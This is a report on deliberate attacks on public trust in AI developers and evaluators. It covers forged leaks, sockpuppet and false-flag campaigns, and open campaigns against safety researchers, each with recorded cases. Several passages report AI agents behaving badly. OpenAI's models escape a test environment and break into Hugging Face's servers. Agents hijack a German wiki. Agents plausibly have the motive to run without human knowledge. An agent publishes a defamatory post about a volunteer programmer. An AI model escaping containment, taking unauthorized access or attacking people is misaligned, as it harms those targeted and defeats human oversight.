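# Deliberate attacks on public trust in AI developers and evaluators, and what they would cost safety

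## What counts as a deliberate attack on trust

Public trust in an AI company, researcher or testing body is people's willingness to rely on its claims without checking them. A reputational attack is a deliberate effort to lower that trust, either by deception or by discrediting a person instead of answering their claim. Climate scientists and vaccine makers faced such attacks long before AI companies did. In AI, these attacks matter for safety because very few people can inspect the most capable systems, so everyone else, including lawmakers, has to decide whose claims to trust.

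### The parties, and why they need to be believed

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold the models, the logs and most of the knowledge of what has gone wrong. Safety researchers study how these models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some work for the developers, and others work at universities or nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

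Third-party evaluators are organizations outside a developer that test its models or safety practices. One of them, METR, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In the first half of 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its conclusion that agents already at work inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. Almost nobody outside those companies could repeat the work that led to this conclusion.

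Several governments, including those of the UK and the US, have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, gets £66 million a year and tests leading models before their release. It had examined more than 30 models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and until then it had mostly shared results with officials and the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

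The last party is the public office that receives incident reports, which are notices that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The clearest example is California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a portal where developers and the public can report "critical safety incidents" in confidence, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the term covers: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. Large developers have 15 days to report. They have 24 hours when the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

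All of these parties make claims that outsiders cannot check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. Many of the details that would settle a safety question are confidential for good reason or take an expert to interpret. Evaluators see more than the public does, but their access is also limited. They have typically tested models through an external interface, without seeing the internal systems around the model, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026). They often have days instead of weeks to do their work, and receive information they cannot verify, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

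Even the closest inspections so far have been small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

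A senator who cites METR's account of the break-in relies on METR, which relied in part on OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels to be out of reach for now. California's incident office also depends on trust. People who file reports must believe that it will protect them, and people who read its summaries must trust them without being able to check them, because the summaries are anonymized.

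### Trust and trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that more trust is the wrong aim, and her argument applies to AI safety too. Her half of O'Neill and Bardrick's briefing note *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017) calls it foolish to aim simply for more trust in institutions. The aim should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him and lost billions of dollars to his fraud, and trusting him more would not have helped them. Mistrust can also be misplaced. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives the example of parents who exposed their children to measles because they wrongly thought the MMR vaccine was more dangerous.

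A person or organisation is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. O'Neill breaks trustworthiness into honesty, competence and reliability, where reliability means being consistently honest and competent. For an evaluator, this means asking whether it publishes what it found, whether it could have found the problem if there was one, and whether it would do the same next time with a different company.

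How much an audience trusts a speaker can differ from how trustworthy the speaker is. Pollsters can measure the audience's trust, but nobody can easily measure trustworthiness because, as O'Neill observes, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She is also wary of the polls. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), drawn from the Reith Lectures, she notes that people tell pollsters they distrust the police and then call them when trouble comes. People's conduct is better evidence of trust than their words when they have a choice, but neither is much good when they don't. Nobody can opt out of the risks that a developer takes inside its own building, so survey answers about AI companies are largely poor evidence of trust.

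An attack does damage when it moves trust away from the level its target deserves. A reporter who exposes a real cover-up lowers trust in the company but does the public a service. A false charge against an untrustworthy company is an intermediate case. People are right to distrust the company, but they do so for a bad reason, and when the charge is disproved they may dismiss the true charges too.

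O'Neill's *Trust and Transparency* page summarizes the fourth Reith Lecture's argument that transparency can improve trust but can also add to the ways of deceiving the public. Leaks appeal to forgers partly because they look like the purest kind of transparency.

### Forms of attack

The main forms differ in where the deception sits.

| Form | Definition | Where the deception sits |
| --- | --- | --- |
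| Forged leak | An invented document presented as secret material from inside an organization | The whole document |
| Tainted leak | Genuine stolen material released with some documents altered or invented | A few items among many real ones |
| Fake incident | An invented accident, breach or harm attributed to a real system or company | The event |
| Smear campaign | A sustained, coordinated reputational attack on a person's or body's character, motives or ties | Sometimes in the facts, often only in selection and insinuation |
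| Sockpuppet | An account whose operator hides who they are and whom they work for | The speaker |
| False-flag account | A sockpuppet whose operator poses as a member of the group they want to discredit | The speaker's allegiance |
| Flooding | Sending so many false or worthless reports that readers miss or disbelieve the true ones | The apparent number of real problems |

The term "tainted leak" comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital attacks on civil society. *Tainted Leaks* (2017) traced documents that hackers had stolen from a journalist, David Satter, and then altered and released to discredit critics of the Russian government. The theft was part of a phishing operation with more than 200 targets in 39 countries. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said in a Munk School press release that such leaks "plant fakes in a forest of facts"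 and borrow credibility from the genuine documents around them. A victim who denies the fakes also confirms, at least by implication, that the rest is real.

Attacks on trust can also have two side effects that the attacker need not intend. The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty party gains from being able to call real evidence fake once fakes are common. Disclosure cost is what an organization loses by honestly reporting its own failure. A run of forged leaks about AI companies could make a genuine leak easier to dismiss, and could lead companies to expect that anything they admit will be used in the next forgery.

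Many people have a reason to attack trust in AI developers and evaluators. Rival states may want to slow a competitor's industry or discredit its regulators. Commercial and political opponents may want customers or votes, and ideologues may believe that AI companies, or the people who warn about them, deserve any harm that comes to them. Pranksters want a reaction. Market manipulators want to move a price, and by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings (Forlini, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). These motives lead to different kinds of attack. Someone betting on a share price needs people to believe in a fake incident for an afternoon, while a state trying to discredit a testing body has to work at it for years.

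AI agents may now belong on the list too. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an account that appeared to be an AI agent. The account responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such tools, thought the account was running on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. But 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" agent and points out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was plainly people pretending to be machines. The dispute had nothing to do with AI safety research, but it makes it plausible that an attack could come from software whose owner never asked for one, and it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether that has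 happened.

### Three tests

Three questions distinguish a deliberate attack from ordinary harsh criticism: whether the content is false, whether the author is hidden, and whether the aim is to discredit rather than inform.

The best-known scheme for sorting harmful content uses only falsehood and intent. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan in 2017 defined disinformation as false material made to cause harm, misinformation as false material made without that intention, and malinformation as true material released to discredit or harm someone. The scheme is useful, but it has two weaknesses when applied to attacks on trust. It doesn't consider whether the author is hidden, and "malinformation", read literally, includes an employee's leak of proof of a real cover-up, since the employee also wants to discredit an institution. Counting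 only material meant to discredit *instead of* to inform would exclude the whistleblower's leak.

None of the three answers is enough alone. False content may be an honest mistake, and an author may stay anonymous out of fear. Two former officials spoke anonymously to the Associated Press about CAISSI to protect current staff, and California's portal promises confidentiality for a similar reason. Withholding a name is different from assuming a false identity, because only the latter deceives the audience about who is speaking. The wish to discredit is a normal part of opposition politics. An act counts as an attack when it is meant to discredit and relies on falsehood, disguise or targeting the person instead of the claim.

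Aim is the hardest of the three to establish because investigators can't observe it directly. They infer it from payments, coordination, what the author left out and how the author responds to a correction. A critic who wanted to inform people will usually fix the error or at least argue the point, whereas an attacker tends to repeat the charge or move on to a new one.

Some cases are hard to classify. In the 2009 Climategate affair, climate scientists' stolen emails were quoted out of context. Every quoted sentence in such a case is real, but the selection leads readers to believe something false. First Draft's *Understanding Information Disorder*, a guide for journalists, points out that automated systems are less likely to catch genuine content in a misleading frame, which gives an attacker a practical reason to prefer this method. A thief who stays hidden and picks out the damning phrases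 is attacking trust, but a reader who then goes through the emails and asks the scientists to explain one is not. If the emails do show misconduct, that misconduct is real regardless of how they got out.

A campaign is harder to classify when paid accounts spread a true claim about a conflict of interest. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them, and says so on its website. Suppose someone hired a hundred accounts to pose as worried citizens and repeat this. The campaign would be an attack, even though its content was true, because it would hide who was behind it and aim to discredit METR. The credits would still be a fair thing to weigh when reading METR's reports. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, want auditors to be required to disclose their financial ties for this sort of reason. Exposing the accounts would show who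 was behind the campaign but wouldn't resolve the concern about the credits. An institution that treated the exposure as a rebuttal would be using the attack to avoid legitimate criticism.

The label "attack" can also be applied too broadly, to honest critics who are wrong. In September 2026 two mathematicians accused OpenAI of combing through their logs to beat them to a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denied it but, Forlini reports, could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models. The mathematicians said what they thought had happened, and OpenAI could answer. If the charge turned out to be mistaken, it would be the kind of error that scrutiny normally produces. Other criticism that week was better supported, because OpenAI confirmed that it had known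 its agents had hijacked a German wiki and had not reported it. A company that called all of this an attack would be misleading people about its own trustworthiness.

Satire taken for fact fails only one test at first. Suppose a comic website invents a memo in which a chief executive cancels all safety testing. The memo is false, but the site puts its name on it and means it as a joke. If someone then crops out the site's name and posts the memo as real, it becomes a forged leak. People who believe it and pass it on are merely misinformed. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), summarizing Wardle, says that the same item can be disinformation when its creator publishes it and misinformation when others later share it. The tests therefore apply to what each person does with an item, not to the item alone. This distinction may not help the company in the memo much, since readers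 who believe the joke think no better of the company than readers who believe the forgery.

### Why the target matters

"Trust in AI" is too broad a measure to show whether an attack makes anyone less safe. Distrust of a company could lead voters to demand inspectors, which might improve safety even if the accusation behind the distrust was false. But distrust could also make the company more secretive. Charnock and colleagues write that developers may hesitate to let evaluators in partly because they fear that evaluators will uncover embarrassing improprieties, and a company that expects a hostile reaction to the findings has more to fear.

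Individual researchers are more vulnerable to attack than companies because few have lawyers or a press office. A smear that makes one researcher's warnings seem paid for may also discourage colleagues from speaking up.

Distrust of an evaluator is probably the most damaging of the three when it is undeserved, because outsiders rely on the evaluator's work to tell a careful developer from a careless one. If they don't trust that work, a clean report no longer helps a developer, so a careless one loses nothing by refusing inspection. Some people would then take the companies' word, and others would believe nobody. So an attack on a company and an attack on an evaluator could push support for outside oversight in opposite directions. These are hypotheses, though, and the effects could differ by country or audience.

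Evaluators can also lose trust without anyone attacking them. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI's findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry, now that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their concern is whether the center is trustworthy, and the remedy would be to show that it is independent.

### From attack to harm

An attack leads to a safety failure only if several things happen in turn. People have to see the attack and believe it. Their belief then has to change what someone does. For example, a legislator might drop a bill, an engineer might decide not to file a report, or a company might shut evaluators out. Finally, a danger that oversight would have caught has to go undetected.

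Different kinds of evidence cover different steps between an attack on trust and its consequences. Public investigations document who ran a campaign and sometimes how many people saw it. The climate and vaccine precedents come closest to showing real consequences, though in fields other than AI. Experiments can isolate the effect of an accusation or a forgery on belief, but usually over a short time and with volunteers who know they are in a study. Incident reporting systems in other industries provide evidence about when people come forward and when they stay silent, and surveys record whom people say they trust.

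No study follows the whole chain, and it is hard to see how one could at present. Attackers hide their work, so the known campaigns are disproportionately the clumsy ones. Researchers cannot ethically run a real smear against a real evaluator to measure the damage. The outcome of most interest is often something that did not happen, such as a report that an employee never filed. Official records are also only beginning. California's office does not have to start its yearly anonymized summaries until January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Real scandals also make an attack's effect hard to isolate. In the week that Forlini describes, the wiki hijacking, the mathematicians' accusation, a dispute over OpenAI's benchmark figures and a former Anthropic researcher's public rebuke of both companies all reached the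 public. If a forged leak had appeared that week, no poll could have separated its effect from theirs.

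## Recorded cases: fabricated evidence and disguised accounts

Between late 2025 and November 2026, people used invented evidence or disguised accounts against OpenAI, critics of the AI industry, a food delivery company and a volunteer programmer. Many of the posts had almost no readers, but one drew tens of millions of views. Its author disappeared without giving a name.

### False claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data

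In late 2025, a set of accounts on X began posting that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) ties the accounts, which were apparently sockpuppets, to a network probably run from China.

OpenAI made the connection through a different group of accounts. It had banned a cluster of ChatGPT users that it named "Tech and Tariffs". These users hid their location and wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asking for short comments and cartoons that attacked US trade and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called their own social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that swamp a platform with criticism. Other prompts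 used the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI then found the comments and cartoons on X, posted by accounts that looked fake.

The accounts complaining about stolen data had not posted any text written by OpenAI's models, so the company had to link them to the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts through their behavior on X. They repeatedly interacted with that group, and some reposted the group's claim that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other, and every account that quoted it looked fake. All of these accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently of OpenAI's findings.

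This makes it likely that the same people ran both groups, but is weaker evidence of who wanted the work done. A contractor running fake accounts for several clients could leave the same traces. OpenAI judged that the operators were probably serving the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but said it could not establish which institution they belonged to.

OpenAI suggests a motive by pointing to earlier campaigns against rare-earth mining companies. In 2022, a pro-China network known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts to denigrate Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant it planned in Texas. The network then targeted Canada's Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and USA Rare Earth after announcements of new North American production. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both concluded that the network aimed to hurt competitors to China's dominant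 rare-earth industry. China's five-year plan at the time named rare-earth materials as a priority. The posts about ChatGPT appeared around the time the Communist Party adopted recommendations for a new plan that gave AI a similar status. The parallel makes a Chinese state interest plausible but doesn't establish who ran these accounts.

The claims about ChatGPT barely spread. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. The activity stayed on one platform, and OpenAI found no sign that genuine accounts with large followings had amplified it.

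In the same report, OpenAI described a separate cluster it called "Data Center Bandwagon", whose users posed as Americans and wrote that data centers were driving up household electricity bills. OpenAI had better evidence about who these users were, because they had asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. It concluded that they were probably staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. At an online event that OpenAI (2026) held later that month, its investigators added that the users had been active during Beijing business hours.

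The accounts in this second cluster deceived readers about who was speaking, but much of what they posted was not false. They linked to real news stories about electricity auctions, and one request for a comic strip drew on reporting by a legitimate regional newspaper. Albert Zhang, one of OpenAI's investigators, said at the event that Americans had been arguing about data centers long before the operation began. Some of the posts had about three views, and Zhang suspected that two of those were from him and a colleague checking the work.

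OpenAI investigated false claims about itself. It also needs data centers, so it stands to gain if the public associates opposition to them with China. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. But OpenAI stressed that hardly anyone saw the posts, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to exaggerate the threat.

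Nearly three months after OpenAI's report, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which around 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Renée DiResta, who used to analyze such takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that OpenAI seems to have exposed part of the same network. DiResta also reports that a Clemson University researcher reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. That supports OpenAI's account of the data center posts, but the attribution of the false ChatGPT claims still rests mainly on OpenAI's own work.

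### The accounts and news site linked to Build American AI

The best-documented American cases involve a political group that supports the AI industry. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future backs candidates, while Build American AI was set up to advertise the industry's legislative agenda, mainly federal regulation of AI in place of state laws.

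In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a purported reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted written answers for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. The article was to run in a publication called *The Wire by Acutus*. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog. Johnston could not find a reporter by that name, and an AI-text detector classified the email as entirely AI-written.

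Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports Johnston's findings about Acutus. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any writers or editors, and described its work as "expert-sourced journalism". An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's code was stronger evidence, since detectors make mistakes. It contained a form with a box for background information "for the AI to use", suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", and a button to generate a story draft.

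Acutus had also left its editing records publicly accessible online. The site used AI to review each draft, and someone then accepted or rejected the corrections, which took a median of 44 seconds per article. Publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. The AI reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway. These figures show how little effort the site needed to produce articles, but they don't measure how many people read them.

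Some of the articles attacked critics of the AI industry, and Johnston concluded that Leading the Future appeared to be funding Acutus. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the super PAC replied that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had dropped the vendor. The super PAC thus acknowledged a connection but denied responsibility. Acutus also covered pharmacy reform, franchising and nuclear energy, which suggests that it was a service with several customers and is consistent with the denial.

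The word "vendor" implies more or less distance depending on who the vendor was. Johnston also found links between Acutus and Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Zac Moffatt, who runs the super PAC Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, co-founded Targeted Victory.

In June 2026, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer", with the handle @JonathanDoomer, posed as one of them. It claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, called supporters of AI "assimilated", and boasted of mailing dryer lint to tech companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems.

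Some of its posts were more threatening. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", and appeared two weeks before an attack on property belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The date alone does not connect the post to the attack. But people associated with the super PAC had blamed such attacks on inflammatory language from AI's critics, and this account, which was tied to their own side, used the same kind of language.

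"John Doomer" can be read as a false-flag account, because its operator was hidden and someone who came across the rifle post would have had little reason to suspect that a group on the other side was behind it. A defender could call the account a parody, and the dryer lint reads like a joke, but a parody works only if readers can tell that it is one.

Attribution is firmer here than in most such cases because the group admitted its contractor's role. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. The admission doesn't establish that anyone at the group had ordered or read the posts. Leading the Future had also blamed a vendor over Acutus two months earlier. It is possible that a second vendor acted on its own, but this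 explanation is harder to believe the second time.

The accounts do not seem to have reached many people outside the network. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, found in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that almost all of the amplification came from affiliates of Leading the Future, including Vlasto. It also reported that the network used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics and personally attacked lawmakers and advocates.

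OpenAI's connection is disputed. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded the project. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor the Brockmans had ever donated to Build American AI, and Leading the Future said that no group in its network had received money from OpenAI. On June 1, days before the vendor admission, OpenAI had publicly said that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing (fake grassroots support).

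### Disguised support for Nvidia

Two investigations in November 2026 found hidden promotion on a larger scale, though who paid for it is less certain. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had defended Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on X, Bluesky and Reddit for a year. They posted mainly about US limits on chip sales to China, but also attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down.

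The accounts posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. When Nvidia's chief executive faced a damaging news story, six of them defended him in nearly the same words. The accounts most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favors strict export limits. Dozens of them replied to him more than 100 times in total. They also replied to lawmakers who criticized chip sales to China, often with insults.

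Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. Nvidia stood to benefit, but that does not show that it paid for the operation. The same accounts also promoted a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, so the operators evidently had other clients or causes.

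The other investigation concerned real people. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles favorable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most disclosed no payment. One labeled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Lorenz had reported in May that agencies working for the group were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. She knew because one of them had made her an offer.

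### A forged leak about a delivery app

In January 2026, a new Reddit account posted what looked like a confession by a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company. The engineer claimed that the company gave each driver a "desperation score" based on how readily they accepted low-paying orders, then hid the better-paying orders from the most desperate drivers. The post reached Reddit's front page with 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views.

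Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the author for proof. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the author first sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred out. The next morning, the author sent an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas, marked "Confidential" on every page and attributed to a research division of Uber. The paper appeared to describe the system behind the desperation score.

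Newton at first believed it because the paper looked like the AI research papers he was used to reading, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that parts of it were nonsense. The claims also fitted what he already knew about the industry. DoorDash had taken drivers' tips, and Uber had once avoided regulators with a secret tool called Greyball, which the forged paper mentioned. The source also pressured him by saying other reporters had the document.

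Several things then exposed the forgery. The paper supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones that did not belong in a paper on system design. The source made spelling mistakes that the original post did not contain, and could not name a colleague who might explain the document. Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can recognize a hidden watermark in images that Google's AI produces. Gemini reported that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted the account. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company confirmed that companies do not write such documents.

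Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described. The author's identity and motive remain unknown. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, guessed that it was a prank. He also pointed out that invented stories take reporters' time away from real leads, and that Russian influence operations have used bogus tips to waste journalists' time. That tactic is a form of flooding aimed at reporters instead of a regulator.

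The target was a delivery company, not an AI developer, but the case is relevant because it suggests how little effort it now takes to fabricate evidence. Newton would once have taken such a document seriously because nobody would go to so much trouble to fool a reporter. He now estimates that someone could make the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. Length and technical detail are therefore no longer evidence that a leak is real.

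A forged safety report from an AI developer could be harder to expose than this one. Newton needed someone who had worked inside a similar company, but few people have seen a frontier developer's internal documents, and those who have may be bound by confidentiality agreements. The watermark helped only because the forger happened to use Google's image generator. But reporters who cover AI closely would know more people to ask. Newton did not publish the false story even when he half believed it, though millions of people saw the Reddit post without a reporter checking it first.

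### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun wrote a hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code. The agent's operator came forward later that month but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator said he had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source software by itself, and that he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it appeared.

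The operator said he gave the agent little guidance. It looked for projects, wrote code and submitted it on a schedule, and his messages to it were often as short as "Respond how you want." He rotated between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, none of them could have investigated it the way OpenAI investigated the accounts it banned.

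He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But the agent was also invited to revise the file, so the published version does not show which lines the operator wrote.

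Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post unprompted. But the operator's account comes from an anonymous man with an interest in seeming less guilty. He left the agent running for six days after the post went up, and he apologized only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. If his account is true, nobody intended the attack when it was published, so it would not count as deliberate. It is harder to excuse him for leaving the agent running once he knew what it had done.

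Shambaugh thinks that whether the agent acted autonomously matters less than the fact that personal attacks are now easy to make and hard to trace. He also calls them effective. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, which is some evidence that the blog post influenced readers. The other cases mostly lack such evidence. But commenters are not a representative sample, and some may have disagreed with the decision to reject the code even without the post.

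### Why exposed cases are a poor sample

Investigators caught most of these operations because somebody made a mistake. The Chinese operators used an American company's product to write about American AI. Acutus sent its fake reporter to a lawyer who follows AI policy closely, and left its editing tools in public view. An agency offered money to a journalist who specializes in influencers. A more careful operator would have avoided these mistakes. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such work emphasizes Chinese models run on local machines, which would leave nothing in OpenAI's logs. The known cases therefore don't show whether there are many undetected operations or very few.

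Which operations are discovered also depends on who is looking. OpenAI's team searches for misuse of OpenAI's products, and the Midas Project watches the AI industry and its political spending. None of the operations described above is known to have singled out a third-party evaluator such as METR. Perhaps nobody has tried, or perhaps a small evaluator has no investigators of its own who would notice an attempt.

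DiResta's rule that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" applies even to well-documented operations. She and her colleagues examined six foreign networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections, and found that 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets, about 84%, received no likes. Reach can also depend on one well-followed account. OpenAI's investigators described a Russian operation in which ChatGPT wrote a batch of tweets from a single prompt. One tweet had 155,000 views and another had 57, because the first came from an account with 800,000 followers and the second from one with 800.

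The delivery hoax got 36 million views, but nobody knows how many viewers believed it or how many later learned that it was false. Measuring this requires comparing viewers with people who never saw the claim.

Exposing a campaign can have its own effects, which may be larger than those of the original posts. After X's announcement, according to DiResta, politicians began to describe 200 accounts posting about AI and energy as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers. Americans with real complaints about their electricity bills then had to answer charges of repeating foreign propaganda, because of a campaign that almost none of them had seen.

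## Recorded cases: open campaigns against safety researchers and evaluators

The people who invented evidence or ran disguised accounts mostly targeted companies, politicians and individual critics. In September 2026 METR became a target too, and its best-known accusers published openly. The people behind an open campaign are known, but the campaign is hard to judge because much of what they say is true. Readers have to check both the facts and whether the accusation follows from them.

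### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, posted on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and by the "complex" Sacks meant groups funded by billionaires in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many think preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of both.

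Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The largest donor by far was Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

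The basic funding claim holds up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also found that wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and that this had created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. But Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, and Open Philanthropy says it also supports technical research, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as a publicity budget.

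Sacks's claim that this money explains public distrust is much weaker. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of donations. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the American public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships. If donors were paying to frighten people about extinction, they had achieved little by April 2026. Seismic has an interest in saying that safety groups need better marketing, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same point to Roytburg. He added that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it.

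Critics could apply Sacks's charge to any later warning just by connecting the speaker to one of the donors. Such connections are easy to find in a field with a few large donors.

### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, put the figure at 173 million by September 25 and cited polling in which public attention to AI rose more in one week than in the previous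 year.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic. Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Soon afterwards Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed placing outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies.

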